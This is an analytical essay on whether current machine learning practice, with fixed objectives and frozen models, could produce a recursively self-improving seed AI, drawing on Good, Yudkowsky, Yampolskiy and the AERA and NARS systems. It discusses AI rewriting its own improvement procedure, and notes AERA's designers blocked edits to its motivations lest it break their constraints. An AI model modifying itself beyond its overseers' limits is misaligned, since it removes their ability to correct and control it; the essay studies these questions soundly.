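# Is current machine learning practice compatible with a self-improving seed AI?

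## Seed AI, current machine learning practice and the question between them

A seed AI is a hypothetical AI system that starts with modest ability and improves itself, including the means by which it improves itself, with little or no human help. The idea is older than the large language models that dominate AI in 2026, and the firms that build those models do not appear to work that way. They train a neural network towards an objective that people chose beforehand, stop its learning, test it, release it, and replace it with a new version some months later. The fixed objective and the frozen model both look like obstacles to self-improvement. Whether they are depends on what a self-improving system needs and on what "itself" refers to.

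### Where the idea comes from

The core idea of seed AI comes from the statistician Irving John Good. His essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966, often dated 1965) begins with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. By "ultraintelligent" he meant far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

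Good's argument starts with a machine that is already above human level. That machine designs other machines, which is not quite the same as changing itself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), proposed a lower starting point for self-improvement. In a mailing-list message of November 1999, he said he had invented the term "seed AI" and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture (Yudkowsky, 1999). The AI redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can build nanotechnology.

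Yudkowsky developed the idea in *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001). The glossary of a companion work, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), defines a seed AI as one "designed for self-understanding, self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement". The fullest account is *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a chapter he drafted in 2002 and published in 2007. In it, he asks the reader to imagine a mind that begins as a set of "primitive and awkward subsystems that nonetheless form a complete supersystem". The mind uses whatever intelligence it has, however little, to improve those subsystems.

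A seed in this sense is a substantial program. Yudkowsky wrote in the chapter that developers could not rely on exponential growth from an unintelligent core, and that recursive self-improvement is a consequence of having a seed AI, not an easy way to get AI in the first place. In a message of the same year, Yudkowsky (2002) guessed that general intelligence would take 80% of the effort of building a seed AI, with 10% for making it self-improving and 10% for making it "Friendly", his word for an AI that benefits people and does not harm them. *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) similarly describes a stage of unintelligent self-modification while developers work toward general intelligence, then a stage in which the system uses its general intelligence to modify itself, and then a stage in which its skills, especially in design, are brought up to the human level.

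### The narrow and the wide definition

Taken literally, the 1999 message describes a program that edits its own source code. Yudkowsky's announcement *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published* again defines a seed AI as one that can understand and rewrite its own source code. *Seed AI*, an entry by prhodes, Dixon-Luinenburg and colleagues in the wiki of the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety research), still uses this narrow definition, and adds that the rewriting must happen without human intervention and preserve the program's original goals.

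The wide definition covers any initial system that grows by improving itself, whichever part it changes. The 2002 chapter supports this reading. In it, Yudkowsky distinguishes between a system's acquired expertise, its more basic cognitive talents, and the computational subsystems underneath. Ordinary learning improves expertise, but in a seed AI, skill in a domain such as programming can "wrap around" and improve the talents and subsystems that produced it.

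He also contrasts weak with strong self-improvement, a distinction that does not depend on source code. In the weak kind, an improver of roughly constant intelligence works on a growing store of content. His example is human culture, where each piece of knowledge makes the next easier to acquire, but the brains acquiring it have stayed much the same. In the strong kind, which he reserves for seed AI, improvements to the content make the improver more intelligent.

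The difference between the two definitions matters in practice for a large language model, because its abilities lie mostly in its weights, the billions of numbers that training sets, and very little in its short source code. Rewriting that code to make the model run faster would not add to its knowledge. A system that changed its own weights by a method it had devised, without changing its source code, would fail the narrow definition while doing more or less what Yudkowsky had in mind. The wide definition is therefore better for judging present systems, although whether self-improvement then builds on itself depends on further conditions, such as whether the system goes on to use its improved methods.

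### How developers make and use a large language model

Developers start a language model as a very large network whose weights have random values. Some researchers have instead tried to grow other kinds of AI from a small hand-written seed. A weight scales a signal passing through the network, so a weight of 2 turns an incoming 3 into a 6.

**Pretraining** comes first. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training objective is a loss, a number that training makes smaller. For each position in the text it is

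loss = −ln *p*(the token that actually came next).

Suppose the text runs "The capital of France is" and then "Paris". If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69; at a probability of 0.9 it is about 0.11. A training program works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

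where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η for the size of the step. Take the single weight of 2 again, and say that the right output was 9, with the squared error as the loss. One step with η = 0.01 moves the weight to 2.18 and the output from 6 to 6.54. Pretraining repeats this over trillions of tokens.

A pretrained model continues text, but it does not reliably follow instructions or finish long tasks. Developers usually train it next on example conversations and then with **reinforcement learning**. The model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more probable. The objective is now to increase this score, called the reward. For example, a model might try an algebra problem eight times and get it right twice. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,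 the average reward is 0.25. One common method then raises the probability of each right attempt in proportion to 0.75, its margin over the average, and lowers the probability of each wrong attempt in proportion to 0.25.

An **evaluator** is whatever does the scoring. For the algebra problem, it can be a few lines of code that compare the answer with the known solution. For a formal proof it is a proof checker, and for an essay it may be a person or a second network trained to predict what people prefer. Evaluators also have uses outside training. For example, a programmer who keeps the version of a program that passes 38 of 40 tests and discards the version that passes 35 is using the test suite as an evaluator.

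People choose the loss, the tasks and the reward. They often revise these between training runs, and they may stop a run partway through if the reward turns out to encourage the wrong thing. The model usually makes none of these decisions.

When training ends, developers freeze the weights. They then test the model for ability and dangerous behaviour, and the results apply to the public release because it has the same weights. Many copies serve many users at once, and conversations don't change the weights, so the model can repeat a mistake that a user corrected the day before.

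Within a single conversation, though, the model does adapt to what is in the prompt, while its weights stay the same. This is called **in-context learning**. Suppose a prompt pairs the complaint "parcel arrived late" with the code K7 and "screen broken" with M2, and then gives "lens cracked" with no code. A capable model will answer M2. The codes are invented, so the model cannot have learned them in training. In a new conversation without those examples, it has no way to produce the right code.

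Deployment in 2026 usually also involves a **harness**, the program around the model that gives it instructions, tools and memory, turning it into an agent. For example, a programmer might ask an agent to repair a function that mishandles leap years. The harness puts the request and the relevant file into the prompt, and the model writes a command that runs the tests. The harness executes the command and adds the output to the prompt. This repeats until the tests pass. If the model then records in a notes file that dates in this project are in day-month order, the harness can put that note into the prompt next week. The agent then behaves differently even though the model's weights haven't changed.

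Eventually the developers train a new version. They may start from random weights or continue from the old ones, with new data, new tasks and perhaps a new reward. They base these choices partly on what they learned from the old version in use. Then they freeze the new weights and the process starts over.

### The incompatibility argument

Put next to the description of a seed AI, this way of working seems to fall short twice over:

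1. A seed AI must be able to revise what it aims at in learning.
2. A seed AI must learn while it works.
3. Under current practice, people fix what the model aims at in learning before training starts.
4. Under current practice, developers freeze the weights before the model goes to work, so it does not learn while it works.
5. Therefore current practice cannot yield a seed AI.

Premise 1 rests on the idea that a measure people designed for a weak system becomes less informative as the system gets stronger. Once every candidate change passes all 40 tests, the tests no longer help in choosing between candidates, and a system that cannot set itself harder tests has nothing left to improve towards. Premise 2 rests on the idea that gains have to accumulate. If the system loses what it learned once the work is done, each round of improvement starts from the same point as the last.

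Premises 1 and 3 are together enough for the conclusion, and so are premises 2 and 4. Anyone who wants to reject the argument therefore has to find a fault in each pair.

"What it aims at in learning" means the training objective, which can change while a system's larger purpose stays the same. Premise 1 can therefore be consistent with the requirement from prhodes and colleagues that a seed AI preserve its original goals, though the two seem opposed. A system built to prove theorems, for example, could keep that purpose while changing which problems it practises on and how it scores its practice. Yudkowsky expected a young AI to work at first on small parts of itself, with simple, clear-cut performance metrics that its programmers supplied. To fit his account, premise 1 must concern what the system can eventually do rather than what it must do at first.

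The word "learn" in premises 2 and 4 is even looser. Strictly, it means only a change of weights, but it can also mean any lasting change in behaviour that comes from experience. In that broader sense, the line in the notes file is a very small piece of learning.

### What counts as the system

Premises 3 and 4 are about the model, but the conclusion is about anything current practice could produce. Getting from the premises to the conclusion requires deciding what counts as part of the system.

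If the system is only the model, meaning the weights and the code that runs them, both premises are true almost by definition. If it includes the harness, its notes, instructions, tools and perhaps the harness code can change after deployment. If it includes the whole laboratory, with its researchers, training code and earlier models, the system revises its training objectives with every version and learns from every release. The laboratory clearly improves its products, but people do so much of the work that it is unclear whether this is *self*-improvement.

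The early texts do not settle whether a seed AI must rewrite itself or can build a successor. Good wrote of a machine that designs better machines, so a model that trained its own successor would fit his description well even if its own weights never changed. The seed AI of Yudkowsky's 1999 message is a single program that rewrites itself. People in the field still disagree about what counts as self-improvement. ABC News, in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), reported that some leading companies count any contribution by AI to improving models as recursive self-improvement, while others keep the term for AI that does this fully autonomously. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the reporters that a kind of recursive self-improvement has been under way for years, since people use one generation of models to write code for the systems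 that create the next.

Human involvement alone does not decide the question either, at least on Yudkowsky's account, because he called the system a "seed AI" throughout its development, including the stages when people did most of the improving. In the 2002 chapter he expected programmers to dominate early development, and he sketched how their share might shrink. At first the AI only optimises code, much as a compiler does. Later it can improve a few of its own components, but too little to speed up the project. It then takes over a significant part of the work, though the programmers' creativity still drives nearly all the progress. After that, the AI and the programmers make roughly the same kinds of improvement, but the programmers are still better at it or have more time to spend on it.

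## What makes self-improvement recursive

Self-improvement is recursive when earlier changes make a system better at producing later ones. Ordinary learning is not recursive. A spam filter that learns from its users' corrections catches more spam after a thousand of them, but it still learns by the same rule, so if that rule makes it learn slowly at first, it will keep learning slowly.

Current machine learning practice produces systems that learn. To judge whether it could produce a seed AI, we need a definition of recursive self-improvement that distinguishes getting better from getting better at improving.

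### Modification, improvement and recursive improvement

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) distinguishes three levels. The lowest is **self-modification**, in which software changes its own code without improving. Some computer viruses rewrite their code to escape detection, but keep the same underlying algorithm.

At the next level, **weak self-improvement**, software gets better at its task while its overall method stays the same. A genetic algorithm, for example, scores a population of candidate solutions, then makes new candidates by altering and combining the best ones. The solutions usually improve quickly at first and then more slowly, as the easy gains run out, but the code that alters and combines them does not improve. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) also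 puts neural architecture search at this level. In neural architecture search, a program tries many designs for a neural network and keeps the ones that work best.

The top level is **recursive self-improvement**, in which the system "gets better at getting better", as Yampolskiy puts it. It could replace its original algorithm with a fundamentally different one, and do so several times, with each version better than the last at producing the next. Buying more memory of the same type would not count, because it would not make the system better at improving itself. In 2015 he knew of no working software at this level. In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues still found no deployed system that had convincingly reached it.

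In the weaker case, one component of a system optimizes another. Yampolskiy follows Yudkowsky in calling this "non-recursive optimization". In the genetic algorithm, better candidates do not improve the code that breeds them. Yampolskiy applies the term to much of what machine learning researchers call "learning to learn". A program that picks the best learning method for each problem does not get better at picking by doing so.

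Yampolskiy's top level also includes a prediction that the improvements will escape diminishing returns and grow with time. This is better left out of the definition, because whether a system's changes feed back into its ability to make changes is a separate question from how much they add to that ability. The economist Robin Hanson argued in the comments under Yudkowsky's post *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) that a loop of factors that each encourage the next need not produce accelerating growth. Yudkowsky agreed that recursion and acceleration are different, and that a process with poor enough returns becomes slower when it feeds back into itself.

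### What ordinary learning leaves fixed

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's textbook definition of learning: a program learns from experience if its performance on some set of tasks, as judged by a given measure, improves with that experience.

Experience alone does not settle what a program should learn. Suppose the data are the numbers 1, 2, 4. If the rule is doubling, the next number is 8. If the rule is to add one, then two, then three, it is 7. The data fit both rules, so the learner needs some preference between them. Such preferences are its **inductive bias**. In machine learning they include the choice of training data, the training objective, the type of network and the rule for adjusting weights. Pu and colleagues write

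h = A(B, E),

where E is the experience, B the inductive bias, A the learning process, and h the learned policy, meaning whatever determines how the system handles a task. People normally choose B beforehand and leave it alone while h changes.

Recursive self-improvement adds an update function U, which revises the bias and can also revise itself:

hₜ₊₁ = A(Bₜ, hₜ, Eₜ₊₁)

(Bₜ₊₁, Uₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(Bₜ, hₜ₊₁, Fₜ₊₁)

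Here t counts rounds of improvement, and F is feedback on performance and on earlier attempts to improve. The top line describes ordinary learning under the current bias. In the bottom line, the current update function produces a new bias and a new update function, which is used in the next round.

Pu and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that keeps submitting code without testing it. The agent might add an instruction to its own prompt to run the tests first, which changes h. Or it might change the rule that selects its training examples, so that more of them show the correction of a missed test. That changes B, because it affects how the agent learns. Or it might change how it revises selection rules, by trying several candidate rules and comparing the results of trial runs instead of counting failures and adjusting a single rule. That changes U, and it makes the process recursive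 if the agent keeps the new procedure and uses it again.

In all three versions of the example, people set the task objective, the acceptance criteria and the budget, and these stay fixed. So on this definition, a system can improve itself recursively without choosing its ultimate purpose.

### Four conditions for recursion

In less formal terms, self-improvement is recursive if the system

1. can change its improvement procedure, the part that proposes, tests and keeps changes;
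2. keeps those changes;
3. uses the changed procedure the next time it improves itself; and
4. judges changes well enough to gain overall.

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, use a looser definition, which requires only that a system modify itself, retain the modifications, and use the updated version both for later tasks and for further modifications. In their formula, a single update procedure, U, updates the system each round by generating a candidate, collecting feedback on it and deciding what to retain. U itself never changes, whereas the formula of Pu and colleagues requires an update procedure that can change.

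Some of this disagreement is only about notation. The system that Zhou and colleagues feed into U includes the models and code that generate the candidates, so changing these can alter how the system generates the next candidates. Any self-modifying program can be described as a fixed rule acting on changing contents, if only because it runs on a processor with a fixed set of instructions. A system can therefore contain an unchanging rule and still improve recursively. Whether it does depends on whether the parts that change affect how well the system makes later changes.

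*Sustained Strong Recursion* proposes a thought experiment to test whether a process is recursive, which is to give it gains it has not earned yet and see whether its rate of progress changes. Yudkowsky introduces the idea with an example about bonds. Someone who earns $100,000 a year and buys one $10,000 bond gets an extra $500 a year, but if they spend the interest, their income does not rise again. If someone instead reinvests 80% of the interest on bonds that pay 5%, their holdings grow by 4% a year, and a windfall added to those holdings would grow at the same rate.

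Yudkowsky then applied the test to the chip industry, which uses computers to design computers. He guessed that if Intel's engineers had received machines from ten years in the future, chips might have doubled in power every seventeen months instead of every eighteen, which would be a very weak loop. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on ten-year-old hardware, and Yudkowsky replied that a cluster of old machines could probably do it. Neither had data, but they were now arguing about the rate of improvement rather than the word "recursion".

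A system that improves itself must judge changes well, but there is a mathematical limit to how well it can. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no universal procedure can certify whether a proposed self-modification is an improvement. Zhang and colleagues derive a similar result from Rice's theorem. Under that theorem, if some programs have a given behavioural property and others don't, no program can decide for every possible program whether it has that property. "Performs at least this well" is such a property.

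This rules out a perfect judge of arbitrary changes, but not a useful judge of the changes a system actually considers. Both papers allow for evaluation within limits, such as running a candidate for a set number of steps. The fourth condition requires only an overall gain. Suppose a system considers 100 changes, of which 30 would each raise its performance by one point and 70 would each lower it by one. An evaluator that accepts 80% of the good changes and 20% of the bad ones lets through 24 good changes and 14 bad ones, for a net gain of ten points. If it accepts 40% of the bad ones, it lets through 28 of them and the system loses four points. A fairly ordinary evaluator can thus be enough, but its error rate must be low when most proposals are bad.

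It can also be unclear what counts as an improvement. Yampolskiy asks how to compare a program that is better at chess with one that is better at poker. He also cites the researcher Hugo de Garis, who worries that the structures at the top of a system, which direct all the rest, have nothing above them to judge changes to them.

### Gradient descent, self-play and automated search

Gradient descent adjusts weights step by step during training, and each step starts from the result of the last. In the earlier example, one step moved a weight from 2 to 2.18, and the next would move it to about 2.33. Both steps improve the weight, but the loss function, the formula and the step size of 0.01 stay the same. The procedure gets no better at finding weights, so gradient descent fails the first condition. Some training methods adapt the step size during training, but normally by a fixed rule.

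Self-play in games is harder to classify. A program learns a game by playing against copies of itself, so its opponent gets stronger as it does. The program would learn little more from a fixed opponent once it could beat it every time. Some programs also use their current network to search ahead, then train the network to prefer the moves the search found. A better network improves the search, which gives the network better moves to learn from. In that sense earlier gains do help produce later ones, and the rules of the game provide a perfect evaluator of who won.

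Self-play would therefore probably meet the loose definition from Zhou and colleagues. It fails the stricter one because the program's experience improves while the designers' rules for generating games and learning from them stay the same. Pu and colleagues classify standard reinforcement learning, the family self-play usually belongs to, as learning with a human-designed bias and a fixed learning rule. The stricter definition seems more useful here, because a self-play program can become superhuman at a game without discovering anything about how to learn games.

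Automated search for learning algorithms gets further, since it does change the inductive bias. Pu and colleagues discuss several kinds:

- Auto-sklearn chooses learning algorithms and their settings.
- Model-agnostic meta-learning finds starting weights from which a network can learn new tasks quickly.
- A learned optimizer is a network that has learned how to adjust the weights of other networks.
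- Promptbreeder evolves prompts for a task, along with the "mutation prompts" that tell a language model how to rewrite them.

In each of these, people wrote the outer search procedure, and it stays the same however good the results are. Yudkowsky's "non-recursive optimization" describes them well, since one component, the search, optimizes another, the learning algorithm.

The gap can be small, though. If a learned optimizer took over the outer procedure and trained its own successor, and the successor did the same, the first three conditions would hold. Whether the system improved would depend on how well each optimizer trained other optimizers, which may have little to do with how well it performed the tasks it was originally trained on.

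### A compiler that compiles itself

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. An optimizing compiler also tries to make those instructions run faster. Since the compiler is itself a program, it can optimize itself by compiling its own source code.

Yampolskiy, drawing on the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, suggests that the compiler might become 20% more efficient the first time it works on itself and 3% the second time, with the gains reaching zero after a few more rounds. These figures are hypothetical, but they make it easy to calculate the total gain from repeated self-application.

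The second gain is 0.15 times the first. If the ratio stays there, the third gain is 0.45% and the fourth about 0.07%. Added together, all the gains there will ever be come to

20% × (1 + 0.15 + 0.15² + …) = 20% / (1 − 0.15) ≈ 23.5%.

If each gain multiplies the speed already reached, the total is 24.3%. Either way it stays near 24%, however many rounds the compiler runs.

The gains shrink because a compiler must not change what a program does. The recompiled compiler runs faster, but it normally produces the same output from the same source code. A second round brings further gains only if the extra speed leads to better optimization. This could happen if the compiler had a time limit on its search, since a faster compiler could find a few more optimizations before time ran out. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky compares the simple case, in which the compiler speeds itself up only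 once, to buying a single bond.

The outcome depends heavily on the ratio. The table starts from a speed of 1 and a first gain of 20%, and each gain multiplies the current speed.

| Ratio of each gain to the one before | Speed after 10 rounds | Speed in the long run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.15 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| 0.9 | 3.4 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 6.2 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 15.6 | no limit |

At a ratio of 1, every round adds 20% to the current speed, so growth is exponential in the number of rounds. Above 1, the percentage gains grow. Just below 1, the system still improves a great deal but eventually levels off. In the first few rounds, it would be hard to tell this system apart from one that never levels off, because the second gain is 18% at a ratio of 0.9 and 20% at a ratio of 1.

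Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrates the same threshold with a nuclear reactor. Each neutron that splits an atom causes more neutrons to be released, and k is the average number that one neutron produces. Each time the builders of the first reactor withdrew a control rod further in 1942, k rose, and the neutron level climbed and then settled. When k reached 1.0006, the level kept climbing, doubling every two minutes. Yudkowsky warns that uranium is no evidence about minds. He asks whether an AI's returns on improving itself are above or below the threshold, which the definition of recursion doesn't settle.

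A ratio of 1 could not last forever, though the point at which it falls may be very distant. If a faster compiler also finishes each round sooner, a steady 20% gain would fit an infinite number of rounds into six times the length of the first. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky reaches a similar infinity by imagining researchers who run as software on the chips they design, and he says that physics would not allow it.

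A compiler with a time limit meets all four conditions but improves very little. Recursion by itself is fairly easy to achieve, and a seed AI would also need a ratio that stays near or above 1 for many rounds.

### Whether a system must contain a description of itself

A system needs some kind of access to its improvement procedure to rewrite it. Zhang and colleagues present a theorem that a finite, self-contained system capable of complete, directed self-modification must contain a usable description of its whole working body, along with machinery that reads the description and expands it.

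"Self-contained" means nothing outside the system supplies any of its code. "Directed" means the system computes each change itself, from its current code and its inputs. This excludes random mutation and edits by an outsider, but allows a reward signal from outside. "Complete" means the system can write any content into any region of its code while leaving the rest unchanged, and the resulting system can do the same. No program could meet this last requirement literally, because a program that overwrote its own interpreter with zeros would not run, so the requirement makes sense only for changes that leave a working system.

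The proof starts with an empty edit, one that changes nothing. The result must match the system's source code symbol for symbol, so the system must be able to write out all of that code. But a finite text cannot contain a full copy of itself as a part, since a part is shorter than the whole. So the system must store something from which it can *generate* the full text.

Programs that do this exist, and programmers call them quines. The trick also works in English:

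> Print two copies of the following, the second in quotation marks: "Print two copies of the following, the second in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the instruction itself. The quoted half is the description, and the unquoted half is the procedure for expanding it. The mathematician John von Neumann designed his self-reproducing machines on the same plan, with a builder, a copier, a controller and a tape that described all three.

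This partly solves a problem Yampolskiy raised, that a system with a complete model of itself would need all its memory for the model, and would then have to model the model too. A generated description avoids this regress for the code. Predicting what the code will do is harder, and Zhang and colleagues let their program simulate itself for only a limited number of steps.

The proof assumes that the system writes out each successor in full. A program that changes one line of its code in place does not have to write out the other lines, so the argument from the empty edit does not obviously apply to it.

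The theorem also doesn't apply if the system can get its own code or weights from its environment, because it then has no need to generate a description of itself from within. Computers usually allow this. An agent can open its source code file, and an operator can give a program the file containing a model's weights. Zhang and colleagues accept this exception but argue that such a system is not autonomous, because it depends on outside support. That standard seems too strict, since a file store does not propose improvements or choose between them, and every program depends on hardware it did not make.

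The theorem is therefore a weaker obstacle for large language models than it may look. A model has far too many weights to fit in its context window, and Zhang and colleagues find no established evidence that deployed models can read or control their own weights. They present this as an assessment of current architectures, not a consequence of the theorem. Gradient descent changes billions of weights without anyone having a description of what each one does. The theorem also concerns systems that can make *every* change to themselves, while recursion requires only that a system can make some useful changes to its improvement procedure.

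How the system is defined also matters here. If the system is only the model, the files and training code are part of its surroundings, and the theorem does not apply once those surroundings give the model access to its weights. If the system includes the computers that store the weights and training code, it already contains a usable description of nearly all its software.

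## The case that current practice cannot produce a seed AI

The strongest arguments that current practice cannot produce a seed AI come from researchers who have built other kinds of systems. They work in a small field that aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a machine that can learn tasks its designers did not foresee. They mainly object to frozen models, arguing that a system that stops learning when it starts work cannot cope with a changing world, however well its developers trained it.

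### Learning without a separate working phase

Pei Wang and Xiang Li, in *Different Conceptions of Learning* (2016), describe mainstream machine learning as "using an algorithm to learn an algorithm". The first algorithm is the training program, and the second is the function it produces, which turns each input into an output. The training program builds the function from sample inputs and outputs, and the function extends their pattern to new inputs, assuming that similar inputs should get similar outputs. Once the function is good enough, its owner can switch off the training program and use the function for years.

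Their alternative is the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), which Wang has been developing since the early 1990s. NARS stores its knowledge as statements, each with a measure of the evidence for it. After meeting several white swans, for example, it could infer with modest support that swans are white, and a black swan would then weaken that belief. Each conclusion goes into memory, where it can affect later reasoning. NARS also keeps adjusting the priority of its concepts and beliefs, so it reaches some quickly and gradually forgets others. Wang (2021), in *A Unified Model of Reasoning and Learning*, treats reasoning and learning as one process, in which a single step is reasoning and its lasting effect is learning. NARS therefore keeps learning while it is in use, with no separate training phase.

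NARS also has no fixed relation between input and output, because it can answer the same question differently after more experience. Wang and Li accept that this makes it less predictable as well as more flexible. The unpredictability is a drawback, since developers who test a frozen model can expect the released copy to behave the same way. Wang and Li still conclude that NARS's kind of learning is arguably more fundamental for AGI.

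NARS differs less from a frozen language model than it seems to. Wang wrote its inference rules and control algorithms into the program, and they do not change. Two copies with the same memory and experience should therefore behave alike, apart from any randomness or differences in timing. In that sense NARS also computes a fixed function from its whole history to its next action. Wang and Li answer that many small interacting algorithms do not add up to one overall algorithm for a task. That seems right for any single task, because the result depends on whatever else the system has been doing. But a frozen language model also answers differently when its harness gives it last week's notes. The two systems differ in how much of their history they keep and in what form.

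NARS is not recursive in the strict sense either. According to *A General Theory of Intelligence*, NARS gets better at solving problems with experience, but its ability to learn stays about the same throughout its lifetime. It cannot rewrite its inference rules, so it fails the first of the four conditions for recursion.

### How AERA grows from a seed

The Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture (AERA) is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) presents it as a system designed to control machinery in settings that nobody can fully describe in advance. The paper argues that people cannot write all the knowledge such a system would need, so the system must write most of it after leaving the laboratory. The programmers supply only a seed, which contains a few top-level goals called drives, some basic commands,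 some categories of input and a few starting models. *Bounded seed-AGI* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2014) claims that the machine can then sustain recursive self-improvement on its own, within boundaries its designers impose.

A "model" in AERA is a tiny program that links a cause to an effect, and a deployed system could hold thousands of them. For example, one model might link moving a hand that holds a cube to a change in the cube's position. If AERA sees someone move a hand holding a cube, the model predicts where the cube will go. If AERA has the goal of getting the cube to that place, the same model runs backwards and produces the sub-goal of having a hand holding the cube make that movement. Other models turn this into further sub-goals until one is a command that AERA can carry out.

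AERA scores each model by its record:

reliability = correct predictions / (all predictions + 1).

A model that has made one prediction and got it right scores 0.5, while one that has been right 90 times out of 100 scores 0.89. The extra 1 in the denominator keeps models from counting for much before they have a record. For a chain of models, AERA multiplies the reliabilities, so a prediction that depends on three models, each with a reliability of 0.8, gets a likelihood of 0.51.

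When a prediction fails or a goal succeeds unexpectedly, AERA searches its recent inputs for earlier events and builds new models that treat them as possible causes. Many of these models will be wrong, because the order of events is only weak evidence of causation, so AERA keeps checking their predictions against what happens. If a model's reliability falls below a threshold, other models stop using its predictions, but AERA still checks them in case the model recovers. AERA deletes the model if its reliability falls below a second, lower threshold.

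Nivel and colleagues illustrate this with buses. AERA starts with the model that any bus goes to the university. After observing two yellow number 19 buses with different licence plates go there, it forms a condition in which colour and line number matter and the plate does not. When a yellow 14 and a yellow 15 go elsewhere, it adds a general condition that yellow buses do not go to the university, and an exception for line 19. Conditions that mention a particular plate remain for a while, but are replaced if they prove useless.

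AERA runs learning, planning and prediction as small jobs in one queue, ordered by urgency and by how much each job is expected to help with AERA's current goals. If the success rate for some kind of prediction has dropped well below its best level, jobs that try to explain the failures move up the queue. Learning can slow down when the processor is busy, but it has no scheduled end.

The models also give AERA a description of itself that it can rewrite, whereas a large language model has nothing comparable for its weights. Whenever a model makes a prediction, AERA records which model ran, on what input, and with what result. These records enter memory in the same form as data from the outside world, so AERA can learn models about its models, such as one that predicts when another will fail. It also receives data on missed deadlines and cancelled jobs, and it has commands to change the thresholds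 at which it retires models.

AERA cannot rewrite its algorithms for building new models, which are part of the executive, the program that runs the models. It also cannot rewrite the part that manages its motivations, because Nivel and colleagues feared that it might then break the constraints its designers had imposed.

Whether this counts as recursive depends on the definition. Better models direct AERA's attention to more relevant inputs, which should help it build better models, and that probably meets Zhou and colleagues' loose definition. The case is weaker under the strict definition, because AERA can adjust a few settings of its improvement procedure but cannot replace its method for finding causes.

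### The interview experiment

Nivel and colleagues tested a prototype, S1, on conversation. One person interviewed another in a simulated videoconference in which each saw the other as an animated figure, with a table of objects between them. S1 received their head and hand movements, the output of a speech recogniser and the rhythm and pitch of their voices. It had to learn to take over either person's role. Its seed contained commands such as "grab" and "point at", and goals such as pleasing the interviewer, which the designers defined as the interviewer saying "thank you" or asking a new question.

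In the first task, which was simple, an interviewer told an interviewee to pick up coloured cubes and spheres and put them where the interviewer pointed. In the second, the pair used a vocabulary of 100 words to discuss how to recycle six objects, including a glass bottle and a newspaper. S1 received no grammar for this task.

| Task | Observation before S1 took part | Turns observed | Errors afterwards |
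| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moving blocks | about 2.5 minutes | about 17 | 0 |
| Recycling interview | about 20 hours | about 8,000 | 0 |

S1 learned that "it" refers to an object mentioned earlier, and that "there" goes with a pointing gesture. It also handled at least one new situation. S1 had seen an interviewer interrupt when an interview neared its time limit, but it had never seen anyone drag out answers on purpose. When a person later did this with the first answers, S1 predicted that the interview would overrun, and interrupted.

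S1 learned word order and turn-taking from twenty hours of experience, which is very little next to the trillions of tokens in pretraining, but the evidence that it is a general learner is still thin. S1 watched two of its own developers, and in the second task it then talked to one of them. The count of zero errors comes from inspecting videos. A statistical analysis of the timing found similar turn-taking patterns in conversations with and without S1, but those between two people contained more complex patterns. Nivel and colleagues did not compare S1 with any other learning system. They argue that the skills should carry over to other people because the two developers did not follow a script, but they did not test this.

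The experiment provides even less evidence about recursive self-improvement. S1 did not use what it recorded about itself to control its own processing, although the designers had built that function and got it working. S1 also began the second task from a seed, not from what it had learned in the first, so the experiment could not show whether learning one task made the next easier. Nivel and colleagues measured imitation, though they call the architecture recursively self-improving.

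AERA's designers acknowledged other limits. The system learned only from surprises in what it observed, so it struggled with hidden causes. It could not devise experiments to fill gaps in its knowledge. The designers also thought it was too early to claim that the design would scale up.

### Five rules for self-modification

Unlike some other designs for self-improving AI, AERA adopts changes without first proving that they are good. Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, object that work on proofs neglects the harder question of where promising changes come from. They propose a class of systems called experience-based AI, with AERA as the first example.

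Steunebrink (2017), in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, a set of workshop slides, lists five rules for the changes such a system makes to itself. They should be:

- **fine-grained**, so that each change is small;
- **additive**, so that new parts join the old ones and do not overwrite them;
- **tentative**, so that a new part has little influence at first;
- **rated over time**, by how well it does in use; and
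- **revertible**, so that the system can take it out again.

AERA, for instance, adds a new model about buses alongside the older ones, gives it a low reliability, and deletes it if it keeps failing. The proof that a change was an improvement comes afterwards, from experience. Steunebrink told the Future of Life Institute, in *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, that a proof made in advance may not hold in circumstances the machine's designers did not foresee.

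The rules make it less important to judge each change correctly at the start. In the earlier example of 100 proposed changes, the weaker evaluator let through 24 good ones and 28 bad ones, a net loss of four points. Suppose the system now watches these changes in use, and removes 20 of the bad ones and, by mistake, four of the good ones. That leaves 20 good and 8 bad, a net gain of 12 points. (The numbers are again invented.)

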